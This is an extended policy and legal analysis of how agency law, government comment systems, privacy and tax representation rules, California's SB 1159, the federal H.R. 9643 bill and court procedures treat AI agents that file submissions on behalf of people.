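One way around the obstacle is to treat the AI as Lena's tool, like a pen or a fax machine, so that she is the one who files. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of Perplexity's shopping assistant, and a federal law on electronic contracts partly supports this approach. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that a contract does not lose its effect merely because an "electronic agent" helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Courts still have to decide when an agent's action meets that condition. The law concerns business, consumer and commercial dealings, so it probably does not cover a public comment.

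The tool theory works well when Lena has approved the exact text. German law distinguishes a messenger, who delivers someone else's declaration, from a representative, who makes a declaration on that person's behalf. An agent that files a comment Lena has approved is much like a messenger. The theory is less convincing when the agent decides what to say.

Courts have been reluctant to let companies blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told a passenger about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But Air Canada put the chatbot on its own website and could correct it. Lena has much less control over a commercial agent, so holding her to everything it writes would be harsher than it was to hold the airline liable.

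The second theory makes the operator the legal agent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper, imagines a literary agency called LitAI that uses software to pitch authors' books to publishers. LitAI is the author's agent and must take full responsibility for what the software does. The paper argues that the software cannot be LitAI's subagent, because a subagent owes duties to the author and must be able to pay for breaking them. The paper finds no agency relationship, however, when a coding tool updates a customer's blog under the customer's name.

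A lawsuit against Workday, which sells software for managing staff, gives this theory some support. PYMNTS reports that a court allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool had functioned as an agent of the employers using it. The ruling exposed Workday itself to possible liability. But it was not a final judgment, and it concerned harm to job applicants, not the duties Workday owed its customers.

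Operators will often reply that they only sell software and never agreed to represent anyone. A company that advertises "we will file your objection for you" would find this harder to argue than one that supplies a general-purpose chatbot. The operator theory also adds nothing if Lena runs a free model on her own laptop, because she is then both principal and operator.

The third possibility is a statute that gives software agents a limited legal status without making them persons. The main US proposal is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026. It would let people designate "custodial user agents" to deal with large online platforms for them. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* reports that an earlier draft applied to platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers. According to CyberScoop, that draft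 would also have made providers link each agent to its human operator's identity and let users revoke their permission.

Under the bill, providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission and owe users duties that no contract could waive, such as following instructions and avoiding self-dealing. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authorization. The bill also concerns large platforms, so it would not help with Lena's air district. The last column below assumes a similar law for public bodies.

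| | AI as Lena's tool | Operator as legal agent | Status like the one in the AI AGENT Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **May the district treat the comment about the delay as Lena's?** | Probably, until she corrects it | Probably, because of apparent authority | The bill leaves this open |
| **Who answers to Lena for the mistake?** | Nobody under agency law, though she might sue the maker over a defective product | The operator, for exceeding its authority | The provider, for not following her instructions |

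The first two theories therefore lead to much the same result for the district but differ on who pays if the mistake harms Lena. The difference hardly matters for a public comment, which she can usually correct with another one. But if the agent wrongly told a benefit office that she had moved in with a partner, she might lose months of income, and under the tool theory she would have to prove that the product was defective to recover it. The operator is better able to bear this loss because it can improve the software and insure against errors.

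Whichever theory courts choose, they can reject the defense that the AI acted on its own. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Stanford white paper which argues that a system's autonomy should not by itself leave a gap in responsibility.

### The duty of loyalty

The operator theory would also give Lena a right to the operator's loyalty. A legal agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. According to the American Law Institute, this means an agent may not take a benefit from a third party through its position, or use the principal's confidential information for its own purposes. An operator that represented Lena could not accept a furnace maker's money to soften her comment, or sell the information that she has asthma.

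Charging the citizen a subscription for an AI agent would be acceptable under the model law on powers of attorney, which lets a holder benefit from his actions as long as he acts carefully and in the principal's best interest. The drafters allowed this because most holders are relatives who may own property with the principal or expect to inherit from her.

Lena could consent to a conflict of interest, but only if the operator dealt fairly with her and disclosed the facts that would reasonably affect her judgment. Her consent would also have to concern a specific act, or a type of act she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A line about "commercial partnerships" on page 30 of the terms of service would probably not be enough.

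*Agents Aren't Agents* doubts that an AI system can give anyone undivided loyalty, because its developers and hosts, the shadow principals described earlier, also influence it. The paper adds that a system that obeyed only its user might become an "AI henchman" that carries out harmful or illegal orders. This second point is weaker, because a legal agent only has to follow lawful instructions. An operator would be disloyal to Lena if it made its software favor the operator's advertisers, but not if it stopped the software from writing threats.

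The operator may also have customers on both sides of the same docket. If its agents write comments for both Lena and the foundry's manager, it should at least keep their information separate. A human firm in that position might well have to tell both clients about the conflict or turn one away.

Desai and Riedl think developers should build duties of loyalty into model training, because computer science's usual account of agents leaves those duties out. Such training could make disloyal behavior less common, but Lena would still need a company or person to compensate her when it failed.

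### Tax representatives

A US taxpayer can appoint a representative by signing Form 2848, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) power of attorney form, and listing the type of tax and the years covered by the authorization. The representative must be an individual whom the IRS allows to represent taxpayers, usually a lawyer, an accountant or a licensed tax specialist, and sometimes a close relative. The representative also signs the form and declares under penalty of perjury that they are eligible. The IRS keeps these authorizations in a central file.

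When a client signs electronically from a remote location and the representative submits the form online, the representative has to check the client's identity, so the IRS relies partly on the person who wants access. In a newer method, which is closer to Lena's token, the tax professional requests authorization through an IRS online account. The taxpayer then logs in to her own account, for which she has already proved her identity, and approves the request.

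Only individuals can be representatives on Form 2848, so neither an AI nor the company that runs it qualifies. A company can receive a taxpayer's records under Form 8821, but that form does not allow it to argue the taxpayer's case. An accountant can have an AI draft the arguments but remains responsible for what they submit.

### Privacy requests in California

California's privacy law is more open to operators. Consumers can use an "authorized agent", which may be a person or a business, to ask businesses to delete their personal data or stop selling it. When an agent asks for deletion, the business holding the data can require proof of the consumer's signed permission. It can also ask the consumer to verify her identity or confirm directly that she gave permission. These rules don't apply to public bodies, but a benefit office could copy them.

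The software can't be the authorized agent, but its operator can, and the operator can leave most of the work to the software. This arrangement is close to the operator theory. It also includes one part of the duty of loyalty, since the authorized agent may use the consumer's information only to fulfill or verify the request or to prevent fraud.

The same rules contain something like the tool theory. A consumer can set her browser to send every site a signal opting out of the sale of her data, and the business must treat the signal as a valid request without a signed permission or proof of identity. The lighter check is reasonable because a false opt-out does little harm. The business does need to verify who is asking for a copy of someone's data, because a false request could give that data to a stalker.

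### Digital mandates in the Netherlands and France

People in the Netherlands use DigiD to log in to government websites. With DigiD Machtigen, one person (the principal) can authorize another (the representative) to handle a particular service for her, such as a tax return. The principal normally logs in with her DigiD, chooses the service and gets a code, which the representative enters after logging in with their own DigiD. A principal without a DigiD can get a code by post at her registered address.

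The representative then uses their own login and selects the person they are acting for, so the website can record both identities, just as a token does in its subject and actor fields. An AI could not take this role because a DigiD requires a citizen service number, which software does not have, and people may not share their DigiD with anyone.

France's Aidants Connect lets helpers use government websites for people who struggle with online procedures. Most helpers are professionals, such as social workers, and the government must first approve their organization. The person who needs help proves her identity through FranceConnect, the state's shared login, and agrees to a mandate that lists the kinds of procedure it covers and how long the permission lasts. The helper can then act for her through a separate account, and the system records what the helper does.

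An AI could not be the helper in Aidants Connect either, because approval is given to a human who works for a known organization. The service was created partly because helpers were keeping their clients' passwords, sometimes in notebooks. Public bodies now have a similar problem with AI agents, and people will probably keep giving agents their passwords unless an official alternative is about as easy.

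The EU's digital wallets may eventually make mandates easier to use across borders. EU rules list powers to represent another person among the facts that issuers should be able to check against official records. That would help an office in one country check a mandate from another, but this check would not establish whether the representative may be software.

### Acts the law reserves to the person

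Some acts cannot be delegated. The American Law Institute states the general rule that an agent's performance of such an act does not count as the principal's. This would be true even if an AI agent held a valid token.

Voting is the clearest example, though a voter may have help in marking the ballot, which a later section covers. A holder of a power of attorney generally cannot make a will for the principal either. Somebody else may sign it at her direction and in her presence, but she has to decide what it contains. In a criminal case, the defendant must personally decide whether to plead guilty. (Rules against practicing law without a license, which the section on courts covers, are different because they restrict who may be the representative.)

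Benefit and tax offices have their own rules on representation. Adults applying for US Social Security must generally sign the application themselves if they are mentally competent and physically able. The Social Security Administration does not accept a power of attorney as authority to manage someone's payments, and appoints a "representative payee" instead. A representative can sign a federal tax return for the taxpayer only in limited circumstances, such as illness or a long absence abroad. An AI could still fill in the benefit application or tax return and leave the applicant or taxpayer to sign it.

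Testimony is personal for a different reason, which also affects public comments. Lena can have someone else write and file her opinion about the smoke limits. But if she swears that she saw black smoke over the foundry on May 3, the statement is evidence only because she was there. Neither a relative with her power of attorney nor an AI agent can swear to it for her. A district that wants this kind of evidence should ask her to sign the statement herself, even if her agent has permission to file comments.

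## How government agencies admit or refuse delegated submissions

Between 2021 and 2025, US federal agencies had a basic system for delegated filing on Regulations.gov, the website where more than 200 agencies collect comments on proposed rules. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site, let approved organizations file comments in bulk for their supporters until it ended their access on August 8, 2025.

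### A human test for individuals and keys for organizations

The version of Regulations.gov that GSA launched in February 2021 accepted comments in two ways. Anyone who passed reCAPTCHA, the "I am not a robot" check, could use the ordinary comment form, either under a name or anonymously. Organizations could use software to send letters they had collected on their own websites through the comment API. In *Celebrating the 75th anniversary of the Administrative Procedure Act*, Huth (2021) explained GSA's view that such mass comments are legitimate and that the problem was people who filed them under false identities.

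An organization needed a key to use the channel. The key was a code that its software sent with every comment, more like a password than the signing keys described earlier. The organization gave GSA its name, address, phone number and tax number, and GSA used a commercial service to verify the organization's identity.

The organization also had to accept GSA's terms. Its website had to link to the proposed rule and to the government's own privacy notice. It certified that, to the best of its knowledge, the comments came from real persons, and that it would not file its own comments under invented or borrowed names.

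Suppose a man in Ohio found a comment in his name that he had never seen. Tracing it would have worked roughly like this:

1. The agency checks whether the comment came through the form or the bulk channel.
2. If it came through the channel, GSA looks up the key and finds the organization that holds it.
3. The agency asks the organization where it got the man's name and what he agreed to.
4. If the organization broke the terms, GSA can disable its key.

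The third step was the weak one because the terms didn't require organizations to keep proof of consent. A company that sold campaign software to many groups might also have used one key for all of them, in which case an investigator would have needed its customer records too. The channel also accepted anonymous comments in bulk, and these named no one who could complain.

The marketing firms behind the fake net neutrality comments were real businesses, so they might well have passed GSA's identity check, but investigators would have known much sooner whom to question. The channel also capped requests at 500 an hour, so one key would have needed 40 hours to file 20,000 comments and nearly two years to file the broadband campaign's 8.5 million.

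### The closure in August 2025

GSA emailed the key holders about the closure three days after it happened. According to a copy of the email in a forum post, *Regulations.gov API* (2025), only approved uses by federal agencies would continue, and anyone else who tried to submit comments through the channel would get an error message. GSA apologized for the lack of notice but gave no reason. It pointed out that supporters could still use the form.

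Skerry explains in *No Comment*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, that the old channel let people edit a template letter and file it without leaving the organization's website. Now they have to find the right docket, fill in the form and pass the human test. The progressive news site Common Dreams quotes Katie Tracy of Public Citizen, which had used the old channel, as saying that people would have to navigate an "arduous and complicated system". More than 120 groups asked GSA to restore the old channel.

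Tracy and Skerry accuse the Trump administration of shutting out the public to benefit corporate lobbyists. Their practical complaint is easy to accept, but their claim about motive is unproven because GSA has not explained the closure. The Center for Reproductive Rights' *GSA FOIA* (2025), a request for records of any instructions behind the closure, was under administrative appeal at last report.

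Campaigns have found a workaround for the closed channel. *Regulations.gov Guided Copy/Paste Workflow Now Available* (Frontanes, 2026) describes the version in EveryAction, a software package for advocacy groups. The supporter clicks a button to copy a prewritten comment, follows a link to the official form, pastes the text and submits it. GSA does not appear to have reopened the channel, although in August 2026 its developer instructions still explained how to get a key.

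The closure probably improved the evidence of consent in honest campaigns, because each supporter now has to file the comment herself. But it made dishonest campaigns harder to trace, because a letter pasted into the form doesn't carry the organizer's key, and somebody who pastes letters under other people's names still passes the human test. An AI agent acting for a consenting person now has no channel designed for it, so it has to use the form for people and get past a check intended to keep software out.

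### Claims to represent up to 999,999 people

Until recently, the comment form on Regulations.gov let anyone who attached a file say that it contained comments from several people and enter a number from 1 to 999,999. The site added that number to the public count without checking it. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a public lands docket, where the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

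The question had a legitimate purpose, since a group might attach one file containing hundreds of letters. But reporters treated the total as a measure of public interest. They cited 500,000 comments on a proposal to change federal grant rules, when the true figure was just over 164,000. GSA removed the question on September 4, 2026, and relabeled the count six days later.

The inflated total had no formal weight in the grant rulemaking, but it could still mislead newspaper readers and members of Congress about what the public thinks. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to process comments for the government, add in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that a high total can hide the few comments that would help improve a rule.

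### California's SB 1159

California has now passed a law specifically about AI in public processes. The governor signed SB 1159, a bill by Senator Christopher Cabaldon, on September 30, 2026. It has no urgency clause or start date of its own, so under the state's usual rule it should take effect on January 1, 2027. It has four main parts:

- In seven state laws, "person", "member of the public" and similar terms do not include AI systems, autonomous agents or robots. These laws cover public records, open meetings, state rulemaking and hearings, environmental review and coastal planning.
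- Nobody may knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a natural person (a human being, as opposed to a company) appeared before a government agency, submitted information to it or otherwise engaged with it.
- Agencies may use certain tools to determine whether AI is present.
- People may use AI, including autonomous agents, for their own engagement with an agency, if its volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

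The second and fourth parts were late additions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's March analysis, *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), describes an earlier version that excluded AI from the definition of a person but had no clause protecting people who use it. That version covered the state's political ethics law, which the final version leaves out, but did not yet cover coastal planning or the legislature's own records. The Senate passed the bill 38–0.

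The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis for a June 23 hearing, proposed the new parts to separate good uses of AI, such as helping somebody with a disability take part, from fraud. A third amendment changed the description of the detection tools to match another bill. The final votes were 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate.

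The bill's definition of a person may have little effect. The committee's staff noted that no government agency currently treats AI as a person and that the bill's effect was therefore "not entirely clear". Although Lena's agent could not demand records or comment in its own right, she never wanted it to do so.

The amended Public Records Act is also unclear about corporations. It still lists them as persons but excludes AI and "other nonhuman entities", which arguably include corporations. A court would probably let corporations keep requesting records, because the law's findings refer to "legally recognized entities" as well as natural persons. But the findings also state that AI is excluded because participants must possess consciousness and moral agency, a requirement that is hard to apply to a corporation.

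The ban on false representation is more useful because it applies to every kind of government agency, not only under the seven laws. It covers invented people as well as borrowed names, but only when the forger uses AI. A campaign worker who typed letters by hand and signed them with residents' names would not break this rule, though other laws against impersonation might apply. The section sets no penalty, and a prosecutor would need evidence of what the sender knew, which usually means getting the campaign's records.

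The clause on detection adds little, because the tools it refers to are mainly for images, audio and video, and people may lawfully use AI for their own letters anyway.

### How much participation is ordinary

The limit on volume and frequency will probably cause the most arguments, because SB 1159 does not define ordinary participation. Lena's single comment clearly qualifies, but a man whose agent sends one city 200 records requests in a week probably exceeds the limit.

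A reporter whose agent sends the same request to all 58 California counties is a harder case. Few people write to 58 governments in an afternoon, but each county receives only one ordinary request, and its clerk would not normally know about the other 57. The text does not specify whether to count requests to one agency or to all of them.

Campaigns that residents have consented to raise a similar difficulty. If 5,000 residents each authorize an agent to send one letter, none of them has participated more than an ordinary person would. The clause concerns "the person's own engagement", so the agency should count letters per resident and accept all 5,000. But staff may count the letters together if they arrive from one operator within an hour. Delegation tokens with a separate code for each resident on that docket would let staff check that the letters come from different residents, but SB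 1159 does not mention such tokens or require agencies to accept them.

It is also unclear whether an agent with standing permission is helping with a person's "own" engagement when she has not seen what it files. The word "facilitate" in the clause suggests that the agent is helping with something the person is doing. A comment whose exact text Lena has approved fits this much better than one she hears about afterwards.

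It is also unclear what happens to someone who exceeds the limit. The clause provides that the section "does not prohibit" ordinary use, but the rest of the section contains no prohibition. It only defines a person and permits detection tools. An agency could argue that it does not have to answer the excess requests because they come from the AI, which is not a person. The requester could reply that she is still a person however many requests her software sends. Courts will probably have to settle this.

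### The dispute over SB 1159

Associations of California cities and counties supported the bill because automated submissions could overwhelm their staff and crowd out real residents. They cited the South Coast case and claimed that "many" people had denied sending their emails, though the district had only three such denials. Deb (2026), writing for the philanthropic organization Omidyar Network, added that machine-generated comments could exaggerate support for or opposition to a policy.

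Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, objected that officials would have to decide which comments came from humans without clear criteria, and that they could not do this accurately without intruding on people's privacy. Under the Brown Act, California's law on local government meetings, members of the public do not have to give a name or address and may use an alias. An official who suspects that a commenter is a bot would have to ask for identifying information that the Act lets people withhold.

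The First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for free speech and open government, feared that an agency could call an inconvenient requester an AI and ignore the request. It also worried for journalists and researchers who send similar requests to many agencies. Both groups pointed out that the Public Records Act already lets agencies deal with requests that are too broad or burdensome, whoever or whatever wrote them.

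They made these arguments about the version before the June amendments, which partly addressed them. A reporter can now cite a clause that expressly allows her to use an agent. But the same clause contains the volume condition, which is least clear for requests to many agencies. The clause also protects only natural persons, so a newspaper or think tank filing in its own name would have to rely on still counting as a "person" under the Public Records Act.

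The opponents are right that existing limits on burdensome requests are simpler to apply, because an official can judge the burden without knowing how somebody wrote the request. But an agency can't narrow 20,000 public comments by asking the senders to be more specific. The false representation rule also deals with a harm that limits on burden do not address, and California could have passed it without changing the definition of a person.

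### Authorized representatives in California rulemaking

California's rulemaking law already lets one party comment for another. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a state agency that holds no hearing must accept written arguments from any interested person "or his or her duly authorized representative".

SB 1159 leaves this rule in place. An AI agent probably cannot be the representative, because the new definition also covers "similar terms" for those who engage with agencies. But its operator might qualify, since the bill does not exclude companies. The operator would then be in much the same position as an authorized agent under California's privacy law.

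A state agency could reasonably ask the operator to prove its authority. Lena's token identifies Agent 7731 as the actor, so the token would need another field for the company behind the agent. An operator with thousands of customers would also want the agency to treat each comment as the individual customer's own, because the operator's total would not resemble ordinary participation.

### H.R. 9643 and comments "submitted by a human being"

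Congress has been considering a test for human commenters in all federal rulemaking. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (H.R. 9643, 2026) would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible", at the time of submission, whether each electronic comment was "submitted by a human being". Agencies would also have to label mass comments and publish a policy on how they post and consider mass and computer-generated comments. The White House budget office would have 240 days to issue guidance, and agencies would have a year to adopt their policies.

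The original text of H.R. 9643 let agencies post one sample of a mass comment with the number of copies received. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), offered by House oversight committee chairman James Comer, drops this option. The committee approved an amended bill, apparently this version, by a vote of 24–19 on July 22, 2026. Legis1 reports that every Republican who voted was in favor and every Democrat was against.

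The bill appears to have had no later vote, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January. An earlier version reached the Senate calendar in December 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024), but did not become law.

The bill does not define "submitted," so it is unclear whether a comment filed by Lena's authorized agent would pass the test. If the submitter is whoever operates the form, the comment fails, even if Lena approved every word. It passes if the submitter is the person to whom the law attributes the act, because the agent only delivered Lena's message. This second reading would fit the tool theory described in the previous section.

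The bill also defines a comment as "computer-generated" if software, rather than a human being, primarily generated its substance. Agencies would need a policy for considering such comments, so the bill evidently does not treat them all as inadmissible. A human can therefore submit a comment that a machine wrote, but it remains unclear whether a machine can submit a comment for a human. The requirement to check at the time of submission suggests something like reCAPTCHA, which tests whoever is using the form at that moment.

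The reading based on who operates the form would also do little about the problem that the bill's sponsor, Clay Higgins, gave as his reason for the bill. In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Higgins recalls identical comments from false profiles, including some from one man who used many email addresses. That man could pass a human test each time. The budget office could avoid this result by accepting a delegation token as evidence that a human submitted the comment. This test would be more demanding than reCAPTCHA in one respect, because the token also shows who gave permission.

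The table compares how the different rules would treat four comments, assuming that each rule applied to the docket:

| Comment | Regulations.gov's form | SB 1159 | H.R. 9643 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena pastes in a chatbot's draft | Passes | Allowed | Passes, but the agency might class it as computer-generated |
| Lena's agent files a text she approved | Fails if the human test works | Allowed | Unclear |
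| A campaign worker types a letter and signs it with Lena's name | Passes | Outside the AI ban | Passes |
| Software writes and files a letter in Lena's name without asking her | Fails if the human test works | Banned if whoever runs it knows | Fails |

H.R. 9643 requires agencies to verify who submitted a comment but does not require them to reject any, so a comment that fails the human test would not necessarily be excluded. The bill states that nothing in it affects how agencies consider mass comments, but it gives no such assurance for computer-generated ones, so an agency might conclude that it may give those less attention. The agency would still have to respond to a significant issue in a comment from an interested person, whatever software that person used.

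### The Administrative Conference's recommendations

The Administrative Conference's nonbinding 2021 recommendations deal separately with mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. This seems wiser than a single test of whether a comment came from a human, because each kind creates a different problem.

For mass comments, the Conference recommended software that groups copies. It also suggested that agencies invite organizers to file one comment with many signatures, which is similar to the single text with 5,000 authorizations described earlier. Agencies could also post just one example of identical comments if they explained how people could check that the agency had received theirs, since commenters might otherwise think it had thrown them away.

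For computer-generated comments, the Conference recommended keeping reCAPTCHA on Regulations.gov and considering similar checks on agencies' own websites. It also recommended that agencies label the computer-generated comments they identify, or store them separately, where feasible, and that they disclose when they rely on one in a final rule. The Conference therefore accepted that such a comment might be useful. In 2021, however, it was mainly thinking about bots that file in bulk, and a check that blocks those bots also blocks an agent filing for one client with her full consent.

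For falsely attributed comments, it recommended letting people report letters they did not send, even after the deadline, and ask the agency to remove either the letter or their name. Removing the name is often better because it ends the false attribution but keeps any useful argument in the record, where the agency can still answer it. People have to discover the letter first, though, so the remedy would work better if agencies also sent them a copy, as suggested earlier.

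The Conference may soon return to the subject. Marcum and Paine mention that it recently issued a request for information, and they hope their figures on comment volumes will help people respond.

### Limits on volume in the United Kingdom

California's legislators cited British planning disputes as evidence that the threat was real. One example in the June analysis was Objector, a service that a couple in Kent started after opposing plans to turn a nearby building into a mosque. It scans a planning application for possible grounds for objection, ranks them by likely impact, and writes letters and speeches. The neighbors who use it are real and presumably mean to object, so a test for false participants would not reduce the number of letters.

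The UK handles AI-written records requests without changing who counts as a requester. Under the Information Commissioner's guidance described at the start, these are ordinary requests, so public bodies rely on limits that Parliament created long before chatbots. They may refuse a request that is vexatious or would cost too much to answer. The cost limit is £600 for central government and £450 for most other bodies, or 24 and 18 hours of staff time respectively.

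Under the British rule, a public body can also add together the cost of similar requests that arrive within 60 working days, if they come from one person or from people who appear to be acting together. This is much more precise than "ordinary participation", and it applies whether a person or an agent wrote the requests. Each public body counts only the requests it receives, so a reporter could have an agent send one request to every council in the country without exceeding any council's limit.

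One weakness of the rule is that officials have to judge whether people are acting together. Fifty residents who ask about the same incinerator may be running a campaign, or they may live near it and use the same chatbot, which gives their requests similar wording. If the council wrongly treats them as one group, it may refuse all fifty requests on grounds of cost. A credential showing that they are fifty different people would not prevent this, since the rule applies to separate people who coordinate. The council would need evidence of coordination, such as a shared template or a campaign page. Similar wording is becoming weaker evidence as more people use the same few AI models.

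## How courts deal with AI agents acting for litigants

A court rarely has to guess who is behind a lawsuit, the way a council does when it gets fifty similar records requests, because a lawsuit involves several steps that tie it to a person: a filing account, a signature, a fee, delivery to the other side and sometimes a hearing. Courts had these steps long before AI agents existed, so an agent's credential would be useful only where they don't show who is behind the case.

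### One claim from draft to hearing

Suppose Denise Walker has paid off a car loan, but a credit bureau still reports it as unpaid and a landlord has turned her down because of that report. She can't afford a lawyer, so her AI agent drafts a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, for the federal court in her city.

Denise has to sign the complaint herself. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, she certifies by signing that she has made a reasonable inquiry and believes that evidence supports her factual claims (or probably will), that her legal arguments are not frivolous, and that she isn't suing to harass anybody. If the agent has made up a precedent, the judge can penalize Denise for not checking. A delegation token with a fingerprint of the text would show that she approved the complaint, but not that she made the inquiry.

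The agent then files the complaint. Lawyers in federal court normally have to file online, but people without a lawyer may do so only if their court allows it. Suppose Denise's court does, and she gives the agent her password. Under Rule 5, a filing made through her account with her name in the signature block counts as signed by her if she authorized it. The court's log shows only that somebody used her account, but a delegation token would provide evidence of whether she authorized this particular filing.

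Most court rules on sharing accounts predate AI agents. Many courts let a lawyer's staff use her login and hold her responsible for what they file, but such a rule doesn't clearly cover software acting for a litigant who has no staff. In 2025 the US federal courts began phasing in a login code required in addition to the password, so an agent can file unattended only if it can read that code too. A separate login for representatives, like the one in the Dutch DigiD system, would be safer than sharing the litigant's own.

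*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) puts the filing fee at $405, about twice the median in state courts. If Denise can't pay, she can ask for a waiver, but she has to declare her finances under penalty of perjury, which the agent can't do for her. The fee also makes forgery expensive. Filing 20,000 lawsuits in other people's names would cost $8.1 million at $405 each, while the broadband campaign paid about 49 cents per fake comment.

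Next, someone who is at least 18 and not a party to the case must serve the complaint, which means formally delivering it to the credit bureau. The agent can therefore hire a process server but can't serve the complaint itself. Service also brings in an opponent with a strong reason to examine the claim. If a firm had sued in Denise's name without asking her, the bureau's lawyers would want to question her and would probably find out. An air district has no such opponent to check the letters it receives.

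If the case reaches a hearing, Denise has to appear and answer the judge's questions. Most cases end earlier, often in a settlement. Her token could let the agent receive offers but not accept them, and the bureau's lawyers could check this before relying on an agreement. If a false precedent turned up, the agent's identifier would lead to the operator, whose records might show where the precedent came from. Denise would still have to answer to the court for it.

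### Court rules on AI-written filings

Rule 11 applies whatever tool produced the text. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Some courts have since added their own rules. The federal court for the Eastern District of Texas tells people without lawyers that they may use generative AI but must verify what it produces. Some judges instead require filers to state whether they used AI. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring a certificate about AI use but dropped the idea in 2024.

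Shah and Levy write that most district courts now require attorneys to certify whether they used AI. This may be too strong, since many of these requirements come from individual judges and apply only to their own cases. A duty to verify seems more useful than a duty to disclose, because a made-up precedent does the same damage whether or not the attorney discloses using AI, and disclosure will be less informative as more people use AI.

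### Drafting help and representation

Denise answers for her agent's work because federal law lets parties conduct their cases "personally or by counsel", and counsel means a licensed lawyer. The right to represent oneself comes from a 1789 statute. Denise's brother could use a power of attorney to sell her house, but he could not argue her case unless he was a lawyer. A delegation token is unlikely to give her agent more power than that.

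The usual reason for this rule is that a bad argument can lose a case permanently, and the client may not recognize it as bad until the case is lost. A lawyer has passed an exam, owes duties to the court as well as to the client, and can lose her license for lying. But the rule also protects lawyers from competition, and without unlicensed help, someone like Denise would often have no help.

Helping a litigant with a draft is different from representing her, because she decides whether to use the draft and signs it. But state laws against practicing law without a license can also cover advice on a particular person's case. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for filling in legal forms, was practicing law without a license. The Texas legislature responded within months by exempting software clearly labeled as no substitute for a lawyer's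 advice. Today's chatbots give far more tailored advice than that program did. These laws target whoever provides the help, so the agent's operator bears most of the risk.

German social courts follow a different rule and let adult relatives, unions and welfare associations represent claimants. In *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*, Sell (2026) reports that Harald Thomé, who works for an association that advises benefit claimants, has proposed letting qualified advice centers do so as well. This would help people who can't find a lawyer, and the court would still have a known organization to deal with.

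### Jerome Dewald's avatar

On March 26, 2025, Jerome Dewald came to a New York appeals court to argue his own case against a former employer. According to Neumeister (2025), in *A man who used an AI avatar in court*, Dewald had permission to play a recorded video. It showed a young man, who had barely started speaking when Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether he was Dewald's lawyer. "I generated that. That's not a real person," Dewald answered. She had the video shut off and said she did not appreciate being misled.

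Deccan Herald's *Man employs AI avatar in legal appeal, and judge isn't amused* reports that Dewald then argued in person, stammering and reading from his phone. He later apologized to the court. He had expected the avatar to speak without his mumbling and stumbling, and had first tried to make a replica of himself but could not get it ready in time. That December, New York's highest court refused him permission for a further appeal in a one-line order that gives no reasons, *Jerome W. Dewald v Massachusetts Mut. Ins. Co* (2025).

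A credential would not have helped Dewald, because he was present at his own hearing and had chosen to play the video, so nobody doubted his consent. The judge objected because he had not told her what the video was when he asked to play it. The hearing therefore doesn't settle whether a court would allow an avatar disclosed in advance. A judge would still have good reason to refuse, since a recording can't answer questions. But courts don't object to all uses of avatars. That same month, Arizona's Supreme Court began using two to summarize its rulings for the public.

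### Self-represented cases in US federal courts

Far more people now use AI to write court papers than to speak in court. Shah and Levy studied about 4.6 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and organized mass litigation. They also matched these cases to 46 million docket entries, which record the papers and orders in each case.

Between 2005 and 2022, people without lawyers accounted for around 11% of cases (about 23,000 a year). In 2025 they accounted for 16.8% (41,490). Nearly all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, whose cases roughly doubled to 39,167, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that the increase has continued, with 29,323 cases in 2026 as of May.

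Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise in self-representation, but they offer evidence for it. The self-represented share rose sharply in types of cases where self-representation was already common before AI, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and barely changed in types where it was rare, such as patents. The number of self-represented cases in 2025 was also above its highest pre-AI level in all but six states, which makes a local cause unlikely.

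Third, they ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023. The rate then rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and probably too few by people without lawyers, so 18% is not the rate among self-represented litigants.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that household debt was rising over the same period and that federal agencies cut back their enforcement in 2025, leaving more people to sue for themselves. Hardship could also explain why the growth was in foreclosures and consumer disputes rather than patents, so the first kind of evidence is weaker than it looks. The article also objects that the detector's published benchmark did not include legal text. This is less convincing, because the detector was tested on the 800 older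 complaints and wrongly flagged at most one. It may well have missed some AI-written complaints, in which case the true rate would be higher.

A second study, *The New Pro Se*, used about 2.8 million filings and found a similar rise among plaintiffs, from 11.33% to 16.94%. The rise remained after adjustments for earlier trends and other factors. AI probably caused a good part of the increase, but neither study can show how much.

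The courts' work has grown faster than the number of cases. By mid-2025, self-represented cases generated 23.3 docket entries each in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. Together with the extra cases, this raised the total per court by 158%. Entries per case also rose in cases with lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5.

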